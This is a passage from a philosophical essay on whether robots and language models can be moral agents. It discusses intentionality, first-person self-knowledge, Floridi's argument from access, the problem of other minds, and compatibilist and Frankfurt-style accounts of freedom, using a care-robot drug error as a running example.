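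For moral understanding, Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. To understand why something is wrong, you must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in your own words, and reason from the explanation to the verdict and back, including in similar new cases. Suppose the care robot knows that it is wrong to get a patient to take her tablet by falsely telling her that her daughter is coming. If the robot understands why, it should be able to work out that hiding the tablet in her pudding is wrong for a similar reason.

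A good chatbot already seems to have most of the abilities Hills describes. Semler does not say that existing AI systems have moral concepts, and she lists simple chatbots with cash machines among the things that aren't moral agents. If Hills's abilities consist in giving the right answers, it is hard to see why a sophisticated chatbot doesn't understand morality. If they involve more than that, Semler needs to say what else they involve before we can be sure it doesn't require experience.

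She also considers whether a being that felt nothing would have any motive to act well. She says it could want other people to be well off, and might even have more such desires than selfish ones, because satisfying the selfish ones would give it no pleasure. Most philosophers already reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure.

Semler's most striking case is a philosophical zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler asks why the absence of a feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. The case is persuasive only if we agree that the zombie knows it did wrong. By definition it functions exactly as a human does, so it has every capacity that is only a matter of functioning. Someone who thinks understanding requires more will say that the zombie only seems to understand. Semler also accepts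 that her argument will not convince people who base responsibility on emotions.

Strangely, if only conscious beings can be moral patients, her robot could wrong us but we could not wrong it, which is the reverse of a baby's situation.

### Responsibility as something a robot could learn

Søvik thinks that human consciousness is not physical and that robots lack it, but he argues that robots could still have some degree of free will and responsibility.

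On his theory, nobody is born free. A child's first choices come from inborn desires or from chance. She remembers how they turned out, and these memories influence her later choices, which leave further memories. She gradually develops what the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio calls an autobiographical self. A choice is free to the degree that this self causes it, provided that the world is not deterministic. A robot could develop in the same way, starting with goals that its designers chose and changing them in light of what happened. Blame for what it does should shift from the designers to the robot as it develops.

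Søvik takes his account of responsibility from Manuel Vargas, for whom holding someone responsible means influencing how they deliberate so that they will want to behave better. Engineers could give a robot the rules "if it feels good, do it" and "if it feels bad, avoid it", and make human praise count as good and blame as bad. The robot wouldn't feel anything, since "good" and "bad" stand for states that play the same part in its decisions as feelings seem to play in ours.

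To show that experience isn't what guides behavior in humans either, Søvik describes an experiment by Damasio's team in which people chose between decks of cards. They began to sweat when about to draw from the wrong deck, several minutes before they consciously worked out which deck was right. He also imagines a man whose wife blames him for leaving the toilet seat up, and who later puts it down without thinking about it. Søvik admits that the man was conscious when she blamed him, so the example doesn't show that blame could change the behavior of someone who was never conscious.

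MENACE, the matchbox machine, also plays better because somebody takes away beads when it loses. Søvik could say that MENACE doesn't deliberate, and he requires a morally responsible robot to be able to tell right from wrong in most new situations. But he also concedes that a non-conscious robot would have no "subjectivity, intentionality or understanding in the intentional sense", so its states would not be about anything. It is then unclear how the robot could deliberate, because it would need a state about a reason to weigh that reason. Søvik makes this concession because he can't see how electrical signals could be about something. Shea's account is one attempt to explain how they could, and Søvik's theory would be more convincing if he accepted something like it.

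### Knowing that the action is one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller have a more demanding idea of responsibility, in which people deserve praise or blame for what they have done, whether or not the praise or blame improves them. To be responsible, an agent must have enough control over its action, which they understand as responsiveness to reasons. It must also be aware of the action, whether it is right or wrong, its likely consequences and the alternatives. They see no reason why an AI system couldn't represent the last three, but awareness of the action is a difficulty because the agent must be aware of it as its own.

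They illustrate this with Marta, who takes a test that turns people's noses a different colour if they have COVID-19. She misses the change because of the light in her room and sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she now knows that Marta is doing something wrong, but not that she herself is. Philosophers call the thought she lacks a first-person or *de se* representation.

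The care robot could be in a similar position. Suppose it reads in the hospital's records that Unit 7 gave a woman the wrong drug. Storing the sentence "Unit 7 is me" wouldn't help if "me" were just another name for Unit 7. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller make this point with an example adapted from David Lewis. Two robots, C3PO and R2D2, know every impersonal fact about the room they are in, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. C3PO still can't deduce from these facts that it is C3PO.

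Some philosophers explain first-person representation by consciousness. If they are right, Semler has left out a capacity that requires experience. Semler mentions the argument only in a footnote. Sebastián has proposed instead that the most basic first-person states are those that help a system to maintain itself, as living things do. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do the same. Others, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave the question open.

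The case for requiring consciousness here seems fairly weak. Marta's ignorance affects what she does, because she could turn back if she knew that she was the one with COVID-19. A robot that read "Unit 7 must stop" and immediately stopped its own arm would have at least this practical part of self-knowledge. C3PO could also find out which robot it was by deciding to be quiet and noticing which of the two stopped talking. This works only if C3PO keeps track of which decisions are its own, but a control system connected to one body can do that by recording its own commands, without feeling anything. Someone who thinks first-person thought involves more than this would have to explain why responsibility requires the rest.

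### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, divide this question into whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have dispositions to act. On the first, they consider theories on which a state represents something because it carries information about it, is caused by it, shares its structure or has the function of tracking it. They argue, partly from research into the models' internal workings, that language models meet key conditions of each theory. The journal version, which also discusses Claude and Gemini, makes the same case. Their argument would answer Searle's claim that a computer's states are about things only because people interpret them that way, but to be a belief, a representation must also guide what the system does.

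*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) first defends bibliotechnism, the view that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written. On this view, even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human sentences in the training data. But suppose you ask a chatbot to name your new medicine trolley, and it answers "Juniper" and then tells you where to park Juniper. Nobody in the training data used that name for your trolley, so it is hard to explain how the chatbot could have inherited the name's meaning. The explanation would be simple if the chatbot intended to refer to the trolley, and an interpretationist can say that it does, because attributing this intention explains its behaviour well.

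We don't have to accept this on the basis of the example. Perhaps "Juniper" refers to the trolley because of what you intend, since you asked for the name and will use it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* offers another alternative, on which a model's words refer derivatively, because of the intentions behind its design. On that view, the chatbot is more like the map by the hospital lift.

Freire and colleagues reviewed the debate in September 2026 and found no strong evidence that language models or other AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. They point out that people attribute minds easily. In one experiment, people described moving triangles and circles as chasing and fearing one another, and users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, thought that it understood them. Cappelen and Dever reply that the impression soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts through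 long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that a more convincing performance might just produce a stronger illusion.

Freire and colleagues are right that an impression of understanding proves little, but an interpretationist relies on successful prediction instead. People who attributed understanding to ELIZA would often have predicted its next reply wrongly, while someone who supposes that a current chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France will correctly predict its answers to many questions about trains, embassies and maps. Freire and colleagues would call this as-if intentionality and ask for independent evidence of real intentionality. The interpretationist denies that there is anything more to find, so their verdict depends partly on rejecting a theory of belief that many philosophers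 take seriously.

But interpretationists don't have to attribute to a language model every belief it expresses. Freire and colleagues also report that the value preferences models express can change greatly with the prompt's wording, and that models can answer from incompatible moral perspectives. If a chatbot tells a nurse that lying to a patient is wrong, but tells a worried son that it is permissible, attributing either opinion to the chatbot will predict its behaviour badly. By the interpretationist's own standard, it has no settled belief on the matter. People are inconsistent too, so this is a matter of degree, but the beliefs a moral agent most needs seem to be the least stable ones in these models.

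In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) holds that moral agents need intentional states but not consciousness. On this view, artificial systems already have intentional states in the same sense that a company does, because their internal states play the right role and we can interpret them accordingly. But Gudmunsen doesn't think intentional states are enough for moral agency, and concludes that no existing machine is a moral agent. Designers can make a machine respond to moral reasons or leave it free to develop its own way of acting, but according to Gudmunsen they normally can't do both.

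## Does the difficulty of observing minds make intentionality an unusable requirement?

Gudmunsen thinks artificial systems already have intentional states, while Deborah Johnson thinks they have none of their own. Floridi thinks we can decide whether a robot is a moral agent without settling this disagreement. His main reason is that nobody can observe an agent's mind, so we should not make moral agency depend on what is in it.

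### The argument from access

Floridi is replying to an objection. According to the objection, a robot that behaves as if it had goals is still not a moral agent, because a moral agent must mean what it does, want to act in a particular way, and be aware of what it is doing. He calls intentional states "a nice but unnecessary condition" and gives roughly this argument:

1. If moral agents must have intentional states, we need privileged access to a thing's mental states to tell whether it is a moral agent.
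2. Privileged access would be either a God's-eye view from outside or an inner intuition of the kind Descartes thought we have of our own minds.
3. Such access is possible in theory, but nobody can guarantee it in practice.
4. So we should decide whether something is a moral agent only by what we can observe.

On this view, anything that plays the "moral game" is a moral agent. Whether it means to play, or knows it is playing, matters only when we ask whether it is responsible for what it did.

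The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps. Suppose a forger makes a £20 note that no bank or laboratory could tell from a real one. It is still a forgery, because a note is genuine only if the Bank of England issued it. A shopkeeper who checks the note carefully and accepts it has done nothing wrong, but she is mistaken in thinking it is real. Similarly, a robot might pass every test we could give it and still lack something that moral agency requires. The difficulty of knowing about intentional states shows at most that we will sometimes be unable to tell which things are moral agents.

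People care where even a perfect forgery came from, because the shopkeeper will lose her £20 if the forger confesses and gives the police the serial number. Floridi could answer that nobody has a reason to care, since the forgery buys as much as any other note, but that overlooks this risk. Evidence about a person's intentions can also turn up late, for example in a diary.

There is a better way to get from the third step to the fourth. If nobody had ever been able to tell a forged banknote from a real one, it is hard to see how people could have learned to use the word "forged". Similarly, if people never had any evidence about one another's intentional states, it would be strange for an everyday notion like moral agency to depend on those states. The principle is reasonable, but it helps Floridi only if intentional states are inaccessible in nearly every case. A few hard cases are not enough,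 since some forged banknotes are hard to detect too.

### How people find out what others intend

Theriault and Young (2014) describe a man reaching for his pen. We see an arm and fingers, but we infer that he wants the pen, and we may predict that he is about to write something even if no paper is in sight. If someone hands him a sheet and he starts writing, we have some evidence that we were right.

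Courts make the same kind of inference when much more depends on it. Suppose the nurse who injected morphine is on trial, and she says she thought the vial held saline. The jury can judge her claim without seeing into her mind. The prosecutor can ask why she took the vial from a locked cupboard that contains only controlled drugs, and why she altered the patient's record afterwards. If the vial had the wrong label and she called for help as soon as the patient stopped breathing, the jury will probably believe her. Juries make mistakes, but the legal standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which doesn't require certainty.

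Many crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind, but under strict liability a factory that pollutes a river can be guilty even if nobody there meant to pollute it. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that the weight people give to mental states varies with the legal regime, the culture, time pressure, and whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. Some cultures have a norm of "opacity of mind", which discourages people from claiming to know what others are thinking. This norm gives Floridi some support, because it suggests that a community can have a working morality while saying little about minds. But if intentional states were as inaccessible as his argument requires, it would be hard to explain why so many other people rely on them.

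The first step of the argument therefore seems false. Floridi mentions a God's-eye view and inner intuition but leaves out the ordinary method of inferring people's intentions from what they do and say.

Floridi could stress the word "guarantee", since behaviour can't guarantee that we are right about someone's intentions. But nobody can guarantee that a system meets Floridi's own criteria. We infer that a machine is adaptable from how it behaves over time, and the machine programmed to play badly for its first 200 games would fool us. If the lack of a guarantee rules out requiring intentional states, it also rules out requiring adaptability. If good evidence is enough for adaptability, Floridi needs another reason why it isn't enough for intentions.

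One possible reason is that adaptability is a pattern in a system's behavior, while a belief is hidden behind that behavior. But this assumes a view of the mind that interpretationists reject. They hold that a belief is also a pattern in behavior, so it is no more hidden than adaptability.

In *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, Pellegrino and Garasic (2020) similarly call Floridi's decision to do without machine minds "a hasty surrender", because he seems to assume that having a mind requires a biological brain or conscious experience. They prefer Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind model, which holds that human thinking often consists partly of processes outside the skull, such as using a device to remember things. They argue that if a mind can emerge from a system of a brain and some tools, another mind might emerge from a system with no biological parts.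 They claim only that this is conceptually possible.

Their positive argument needs more support, because a notebook may be part of someone's memory only because a brain reads it. But their complaint about Floridi doesn't depend on that argument. He can't avoid the question of what minds are by saying that they are inaccessible, because how accessible they are depends on what they are.

### The same problem for responsibility

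Floridi can't do without intentional states altogether. In the preface to his book, he lists intentionality among the "very foggy ideas" on which ethics relies too much, but he later writes that an agent is morally responsible for something only if it is the source of that thing and has the right intentional states. If we can't learn enough about intentional states to decide who is a moral agent, we can't learn enough to decide who is responsible, and the court would have to acquit every nurse. If we can learn enough to convict a nurse, the argument from access gives us no reason to leave intentional states out of the definition of a moral agent.

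Floridi's own example of an agent without responsibility is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. To say that Oedipus was not responsible, Floridi has to know what Oedipus believed. He knows this in the ordinary way, from what Oedipus says and does in the play.

He could reply that we first need to identify where a harm came from, often quickly, and can take longer to decide whether anyone was to blame. A hospital similarly treats an injured cyclist before anyone asks who caused the accident. This reply is consistent, but it shifts the argument from the difficulty of observing minds to the order in which we need to know things.

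I think this is Floridi's best argument, because people have to deal with sources of harm before philosophers agree on a theory of mind.

When deciding whether a care robot should do the evening round, a ward manager can find out that it scanned the right wristband and then opened the wrong drawer, even if she doesn't know whether it believed anything. She may also be unable to find a person whose intentions explain the mistake. Floridi points out that programs often contain ready-made components of uncertain origin, and that separate programs on one system can interact in ways nobody foresaw.

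Floridi is right about the practice, and the manager should take the robot off the ward. But she would also take away an infusion pump that gave the wrong dose, and an ordinary pump is not a moral agent on his account because it isn't adaptable. The need to act quickly gives us a reason to have a category of sources of harm that includes the nurse, the robot and the pump, but not a narrower category that leaves out only the pump. Floridi puts the robot in the narrower category because it learns. That matters to the engineers who have to repair it, but his critics dispute whether it matters morally.

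### Mindless humans

Floridi has a second argument, which doesn't depend on what anyone can observe. He says that a consequentialist would still regard human beings as moral agents at a level of abstraction that reduced them to zombies without goals, feelings, intelligence, knowledge or intentions. These beings lack much more than the philosophical zombies that Véliz and Semler discuss, which lack only experience. The argument is roughly:

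1. For a consequentialist, what matters morally about an action is how much it increases or reduces well-being.
2. Human beings without any mental states could still increase or reduce well-being.
3. So a consequentialist could count them as moral agents.
4. So even a standard ethical theory allows for moral agents without intentional states.

The third step is doubtful. An earthquake reduces well-being too, but consequentialists don't say that it acted wrongly. Consequentialism is usually a theory about which of the available actions an agent ought to choose, and it doesn't specify what counts as an agent. A consequentialist can hold that only beings with beliefs and preferences choose anything, and that the rightness of their choices depends entirely on the results. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill even wrote in a footnote to *Utilitarianism* that the morality of an action depends entirely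 on the intention, by which he meant what the agent wills to do. He thought the agent's motive made no difference to the action's morality.

Floridi's wording also makes the argument look stronger than it is. We can describe a nurse without mentioning her intentions, just as we can describe her without mentioning her height. If a consequentialist still calls her a moral agent, it may be because he knows she has intentions that the description leaves out. To support Floridi, he would have to call a being with no intentions a moral agent too.

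Some consequentialists might use "moral agent" for anything whose behaviour affects well-being and which we can improve by rewarding, correcting or redesigning it. But this is close to Floridi's definition, and someone who rejects that definition will not be persuaded because a consequentialist could accept it.

### The problem of other minds

Floridi asks us to imagine humans without minds. The problem of other minds is how anyone knows that the people around them aren't like that. Each of us seems to know our own thoughts directly, but we can only infer other people's thoughts from their words and behaviour. Even Himma, who thinks that moral agents must be conscious, admits that philosophers have yet to justify the belief that other humans are conscious.

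Fabio Tollon uses this problem against Deborah Johnson in *Do others mind?* (2021), and he sets out the argument at length in his master's thesis, *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019):

1. Johnson requires moral agents to have inner mental states of the right kind.
2. We can't open another person's skull and read off her mental states, so we have to rely on her outward behaviour.
3. Outward behaviour can't prove that she has the right mental states, or even that she has any.
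4. So if we accept Johnson's requirement, we have no plausible account of how human beings are moral agents.
5. Any acceptable theory must count human beings as moral agents, so we should reject her requirement.

In its place, Tollon adopts a version of Floridi and Sanders's criteria. He argues that mental states are redundant because ignoring them doesn't change how we identify adult humans or assess their moral actions in practice.

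The fourth step confuses having mental states with being able to prove it. Johnson requires only that a moral agent have them. If other people have beliefs and intentions, they meet her requirement even if nobody can prove it. To show that her theory excludes human beings, Tollon would have to give a reason to think that they lack these states.

We also have good reasons to think that other people have intentional states. They have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did, and intentional states explain their behavior much better than any alternative. This isn't proof, but we can't prove that the world existed yesterday either, and historians can still make claims about the past.

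Mental states also matter in practice. Suppose two nurses give the same injection from identical vials and both patients die. If one nurse knew that the vial held morphine and the other had good reason to think it held saline, we assess their actions very differently. A 30-second video might show no difference between the nurses, though Tollon thinks such a video captures how we recognise agents.

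Tollon grants that mental states may play some role, and that a theory that counts humans as moral agents must require at least *apparent* inner states of the right kind. This concedes a lot, because we can't say that something appears to have intentions without some idea of what having them would be, and once we have that idea, we can ask whether the appearance is correct.

### Going by appearances

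Mark Coeckelbergh thinks we should not ask that further question. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), he criticises the standard account for depending on facts about minds that nobody can establish. He also thinks Floridi and Sanders set the threshold for moral agency too low. He would keep the human ideal of a free, self-conscious and rational agent with moral imagination, but ask only whether a robot *appears* to meet it. If it does, we are justified in ascribing "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to it, whatever its internal states.

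Coeckelbergh thinks people already treat one another according to how they appear. Someone who often wondered whether his wife was a robot would seem mad. In his view, courts can only reconstruct how things appear, though they claim to discover what happened in a defendant's mind. He compares moral life to the theatre, where we judge an actor by whether he seems to have his character's desires and don't ask whether he has them.

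Virtual responsibility calls for virtual blame, so a robot being punished only has to look unhappy. Coeckelbergh isn't enthusiastic about this, and he suspects that staging such punishments would make society less humane. In 2009 he didn't think any existing robot appeared to be a moral agent. Until one did, he wanted people to blame users and designers when something went wrong.

Coeckelbergh's account of courts leaves out the possibility of a wrongful conviction. He says that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, and the natural explanation is that they are more likely to be right about what the defendant did and intended. Suppose the nurse goes to prison, and a year later somebody finds a message showing that she believed the vial held saline. We would say the court had been wrong about her from the start. Coeckelbergh could say that the message only changes how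 she appears to us. But if "appearance" covers any evidence that might ever turn up, people who care about her real intentions will look at the same evidence, and it is unclear what his proposal changes.

If "appearance" means how someone comes across when we deal with them, the proposal would change our moral judgements for the worse. A nurse with facial paralysis may not look sorry when she is. A manufacturer could give a care robot a face that looked ashamed after every accident, so that patients would blame the robot and not the company. Coeckelbergh knows that designers can give robots whatever "mask" they like. Chatbots that apologise and explain their mistakes already look much more like moral agents than the robots of 2009 did, but that is a poor reason to hold their makers less responsible.

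His approach is more useful for predicting how people will react to robots and deciding how robots should look than for deciding who is responsible.

### Looking inside a machine

Engineers can record what every part of a robot's software is doing, change one number and run the same situation again. Tollon says we can't do this to a person. We can't, for instance, rerun a nurse's decision with one of her beliefs removed.

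A machine's behaviour, however, is weaker evidence of mental states than a person's. Pellegrino and Garasic describe the usual reasoning, which is that we explain other people's behaviour by mental causes partly because they are built like us. Robots are built differently, so something other than a mental state might produce the same behaviour in them. When a nurse says "I'm worried about the man in bed 3", we have good evidence that she is worried, but a care robot that says it might be playing a recording.

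Floridi's method lets us look inside the machine, since a number in the robot's memory can be an observable, just as a pill in a cup can. He thinks MENACE stops being an agent when we read its instructions. But for someone who thinks moral agents need intentional states, looking inside may be the best way to find out whether a machine has any.

Researchers have begun to do this with language models. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He identified the pattern of a model's internal activity associated with a particular concept. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It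 sometimes reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

In another experiment, closer to the question of intentions, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as if the model had written it, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model tended to call the word an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its answer therefore seems to have depended partly on its earlier internal states, not just on the text of the conversation.

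This is better evidence than a chatbot's unsupported statement that it meant something. But if a model misses four injections out of five, its reports about its own intentions would be unreliable, and the experiment doesn't show that the states it detects are intentional. Lindsey could call a pattern "bread" because it occurred when the text was about bread, but a thermostat's switch is similarly correlated with the cold. The model might also decide whether it "meant" a word by checking whether its earlier activity made that word likely, and it is debatable whether such activity amounts to an intention.

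In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published work on a global workspace in language models. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness associated with the psychologist Bernard Baars, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. A workspace in a language model would be relevant to access consciousness, which Semler thinks moral agents need, but it would not by itself show that the information was about anything for the model. A hospital's loudspeakers may broadcast "Dr Shah to ward 6" to every corridor, but the announcement is about Dr Shah only because people understand it.

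If a state represents something because of how a system uses it, then a record that the care robot uses to plan its round, answer questions and correct its mistakes is a better candidate for a belief than one that only opens a drawer. Searle would not count either record as a belief, because he thinks that computation has no meaning apart from a conscious mind.

Suppose two investigators have a complete recording of what happened inside the care robot before it gave the woman the wrong drug. One accepts a theory on which use is enough for representation, and the other agrees with Searle. They could agree about every number in the recording and still disagree about whether the robot believed it had the right vial. They would still disagree if they had the God's-eye view that Floridi says nobody can guarantee, because they disagree about what a belief is.

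## What kind of freedom moral agency needs, and whether a machine could have it

Even if the two investigators agreed that the care robot believed it had the right vial, a critic could still deny that it was a moral agent, because it wasn't free:

1. A moral agent must be free.
2. Artificial agents are not free.
3. So artificial agents are not moral agents.

Floridi says artificial agents are already free because they are non-deterministic systems, and that we can guarantee the same about human beings. He adds that an artificial agent could have acted differently if it had chosen to, and that it could have chosen differently because it interacts with its surroundings, has information about them, is autonomous and can adapt. He is glad to avoid the debate about determinism, which he considers endless and pointless.

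In this reply, Floridi disputes only the second step, that robots lack freedom. He claims a thin kind of freedom for them but doesn't show that a moral agent can do without freedom. He does ask what more an agent could need once its actions can cause good or evil, and his opponents can answer that it needs control over those actions. If thin freedom doesn't provide that control, they can accept everything he claims for robots and keep their objection.

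### Random numbers

Suppose patients in rooms 3 and 4 are waiting for the care robot every evening. Neither needs urgent help, so its program uses a random number to decide whom to visit first. Most programs only imitate randomness. They start from a number called the seed and calculate the rest from it. A simple program might multiply the previous number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. The robot goes to room 3 first if the result is below 8 and to room 4 first otherwise.

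If the seed is 7, the next five numbers are 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10, so the robot starts with room 3 on the first two evenings and room 4 on the next three. The nurses see no pattern, but if an engineer resets the seed to 7, the robot makes the same five choices in the same order.

The nurses can't see the seed, so the robot is non-deterministic for them, but it is deterministic for the engineer, who can see it. Whether the robot is free in Floridi's sense therefore depends on the level of abstraction, and it would lose that freedom if someone looked at the seed.

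Engineers could replace the seed with a device that detects radioactive decay, which most physicists regard as truly random. Nobody could then predict which room the robot would visit first, but the robot would have no more control over the choice than before. If a nurse's arm jerked at random and knocked over a drip stand, the randomness would excuse her. A nurse who tosses a coin to decide whom to visit first is responsible for tossing it because she decided to leave the choice to chance, whereas the robot's programmers made that decision for it.

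### "Had they chosen differently"

The other half of Floridi's reply is the classical compatibilist's account of "could have done otherwise". The case of Danielle is a problem for that account, because she would have picked up the blond puppy if she had chosen to, but she couldn't have chosen to. Floridi seems to anticipate this, because he adds that artificial agents could also have *chosen* differently, since they have four properties. But Danielle has all four too, since she responds to her surroundings, knows there are two puppies, does things without being prompted, and learns from experience. An agent with these properties can make different choices in different situations, but it may still have been unable to choose differently in the situation it was actually in.

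MENACE has the same problem. After enough losses, one of its matchboxes may contain no red beads. MENACE still counts as an agent when observed over a tournament, and it would make the red move if someone drew a red bead from that box, but there are none to draw. If the box does contain red beads, MENACE could have made the red move, but only because the person drawing might have happened to pick a red one.

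More recent compatibilists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the new dispositionalists, have a better account. They hold fixed whatever in the agent underlies an ability and ask what the agent would do in a wide range of other situations. Danielle fails this test for blond dogs. A care robot would be easy to test, because engineers could keep its software and label reader the same and vary the lighting, the vial and the patient. If it read the label correctly in nearly every trial, it had the ability to read the label on the evening it failed, even if its program is deterministic. In *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) defend related accounts and say they also solve the problems of randomness and luck.

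Floridi would do better to claim this ability for his robots than to claim non-determinism. But incompatibilists want to know whether the robot could have read the label on that evening, with that lighting and that memory. They have a well-known reason for doubting it, the Consequence Argument:

1. No one has power over the distant past and the laws of nature.
2. If determinism is true, these entail everything that happens later, and no one has power over that fact either.
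3. So if determinism is true, no one has power over anything that happens later.

The idea is that if we can't help certain facts, we can't help their consequences either. If a poker player can't help it that his opponent draws a straight flush, and can't help it that a straight flush beats two pairs, he can't help losing with two pairs. According to *No easy compatibilism*, compatibilists who want to keep the ability to do otherwise have had to deny that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and many philosophers find this unacceptable.

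### Jones and Black

Another response is that moral responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) argued for this in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, when almost every philosopher thought responsibility required it.

In the usual version of his example, Jones is thinking about shooting Smith, and a man called Black wants him to do it but would rather not get involved. Black knows that Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other, so he watches it. If he sees that Jones is about to decide against shooting, Black will force him to shoot, with a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to shoot Smith, and Black does nothing.

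Jones couldn't have avoided shooting Smith, but he is clearly responsible for it. Black's presence made no difference to what Jones did or why he did it, so Jones can't use it as an excuse. Frankfurt thinks that when people say "I couldn't help it", we excuse them because we assume this explains what they did. He proposes that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he couldn't have done otherwise.

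Philosophers still disagree about the example, which David Widerker and Robert Kane attacked. A common objection is that if the twitch guarantees what Jones will decide, the example assumes a kind of determinism that an incompatibilist already thinks rules out responsibility, and if it doesn't, Jones could still decide otherwise at the last moment. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) constructs a new example to avoid Widerker and Kane's objections. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, objects that such cases need something that could cause a person to perform an action he can't avoid, which she thinks is inconsistent with what it is to act.

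If Frankfurt is right, the care robot isn't excused merely because its deterministic program leaves it no alternative. But a defender of robots needs more than this. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) points out that someone can accept Frankfurt's conclusion about alternatives and still hold that determinism rules out responsibility, for example because it puts the ultimate source of an action outside the agent. Frankfurt also asks whether Jones did what he really wanted to do, so the robot would have to want something.

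In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory, a person can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Frank Zappa, who is playing the banjo while Jerry Garcia, in Black's role, stands ready to make him play if he hesitates. If Garcia hadn't been there and Jimi Hendrix had asked Zappa to play the guitar instead, Zappa would have switched. So the process that actually led him to play the banjo responds to reasons, even though Garcia made it impossible for him to stop.

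On this theory, we should ask whether the process that made the care robot open the wrong drawer would have stopped if a nurse had shouted "wrong patient". The random-number program fails this test, because it would have produced the same number whatever anyone shouted. A robot that understood the warning and closed the drawer would pass at least part of the test, whether or not its software was deterministic.

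### List's three conditions

List thinks that free will does require alternatives, and that a machine could have them. He gives three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and jointly sufficient:

- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
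- Causal control: its intentional states are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

An adult signing a contract normally meets all three, and a sleepwalker doesn't. List tests whether an AI system meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think so. He borrows this method from Dennett, but he treats a successful explanation as evidence that a system has beliefs, not as what having beliefs consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive and not the ability itself.

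For the first condition, List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how they should be or a ranking of possible outcomes. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, he argues that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, because an accurate picture of the world may help a system predict words. He is replying to critics who say that language models only produce words that fit the statistics of their training data. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates.

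He argues that the second condition comes with the first. When political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she could have voted for another, and that she compared the parties and chose one. If we describe a self-driving car's goals to explain why it drove through a junction, we also assume that stopping was an option.

The third condition involves two tests. Suppose List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. His intention made the difference if he wouldn't have raised his arm without it, and if he would have raised it in similar circumstances with the same intention. Engineers could test the care robot in the same way by deleting its record that the patient in bed 3 is allergic to penicillin and seeing whether it now hands over the drug, then restoring the record and seeing whether it withholds the drug on other evenings. If the robot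 behaves the same way whichever memory chip stores the record, then the record explains what it does, rather than the state of a particular chip.

List doesn't want to attribute free will to a chess computer or a thermostat, because we can explain both well without mentioning choices. This is convincing for the thermostat. But nobody can in practice predict a strong chess program's moves by working through its calculations, and List says a system might have free will if it is too complex to explain without mentioning choices. By that standard, the chess program seems to have a little free will. List might accept this, since he thinks judgments about free will may come in degrees.

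In *The cognitive capacity of free will*, Calì (2023) thinks free will can't be reproduced in AI. He says a machine isn't aware of what it is doing, doesn't decide which activities to perform, and can't explain why it took one path and not another. The first point is about consciousness, which List treats separately. On the second, List compares a system that waits for instructions to a hibernating animal, which still makes choices when it is awake. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coast for months and decides how to respond to threats nobody planned for. The third point may be true of many machines, but people also often can't say why they chose something.

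### Alternatives at the level of the agent

Even if a robot's software is deterministic, the robot may have more than one option, because on List's view what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Rodgers (2015) explains this in *Free will, determinism and the possibility of doing otherwise* with the example of a hungry man who has some bread and cheese. An enormous number of physical states fit that description. In some of them he goes on to eat a cheese sandwich, and in others he opens a packet of oatcakes. Both are therefore possible at that level of description, even if physics allows only one future for each physical state.

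The care robot's random numbers work in the same way. A seed of 7 sends it to room 3 first, while a seed of 2 gives 13 as the next number and sends it to room 4:

| Description of the robot | Where it can go first |
|---|---|
| Two patients waiting, neither urgent, seed 7 | Room 3 |
| Two patients waiting, neither urgent, seed 2 | Room 4 |
| Two patients waiting, neither urgent | Room 3 or room 4 |

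List thinks the alternatives that matter for free will are the kind in the last row, provided that the best explanation of the system describes it as an agent making choices. On his view, it is irrelevant whether a more detailed description leaves the system only one possible future.

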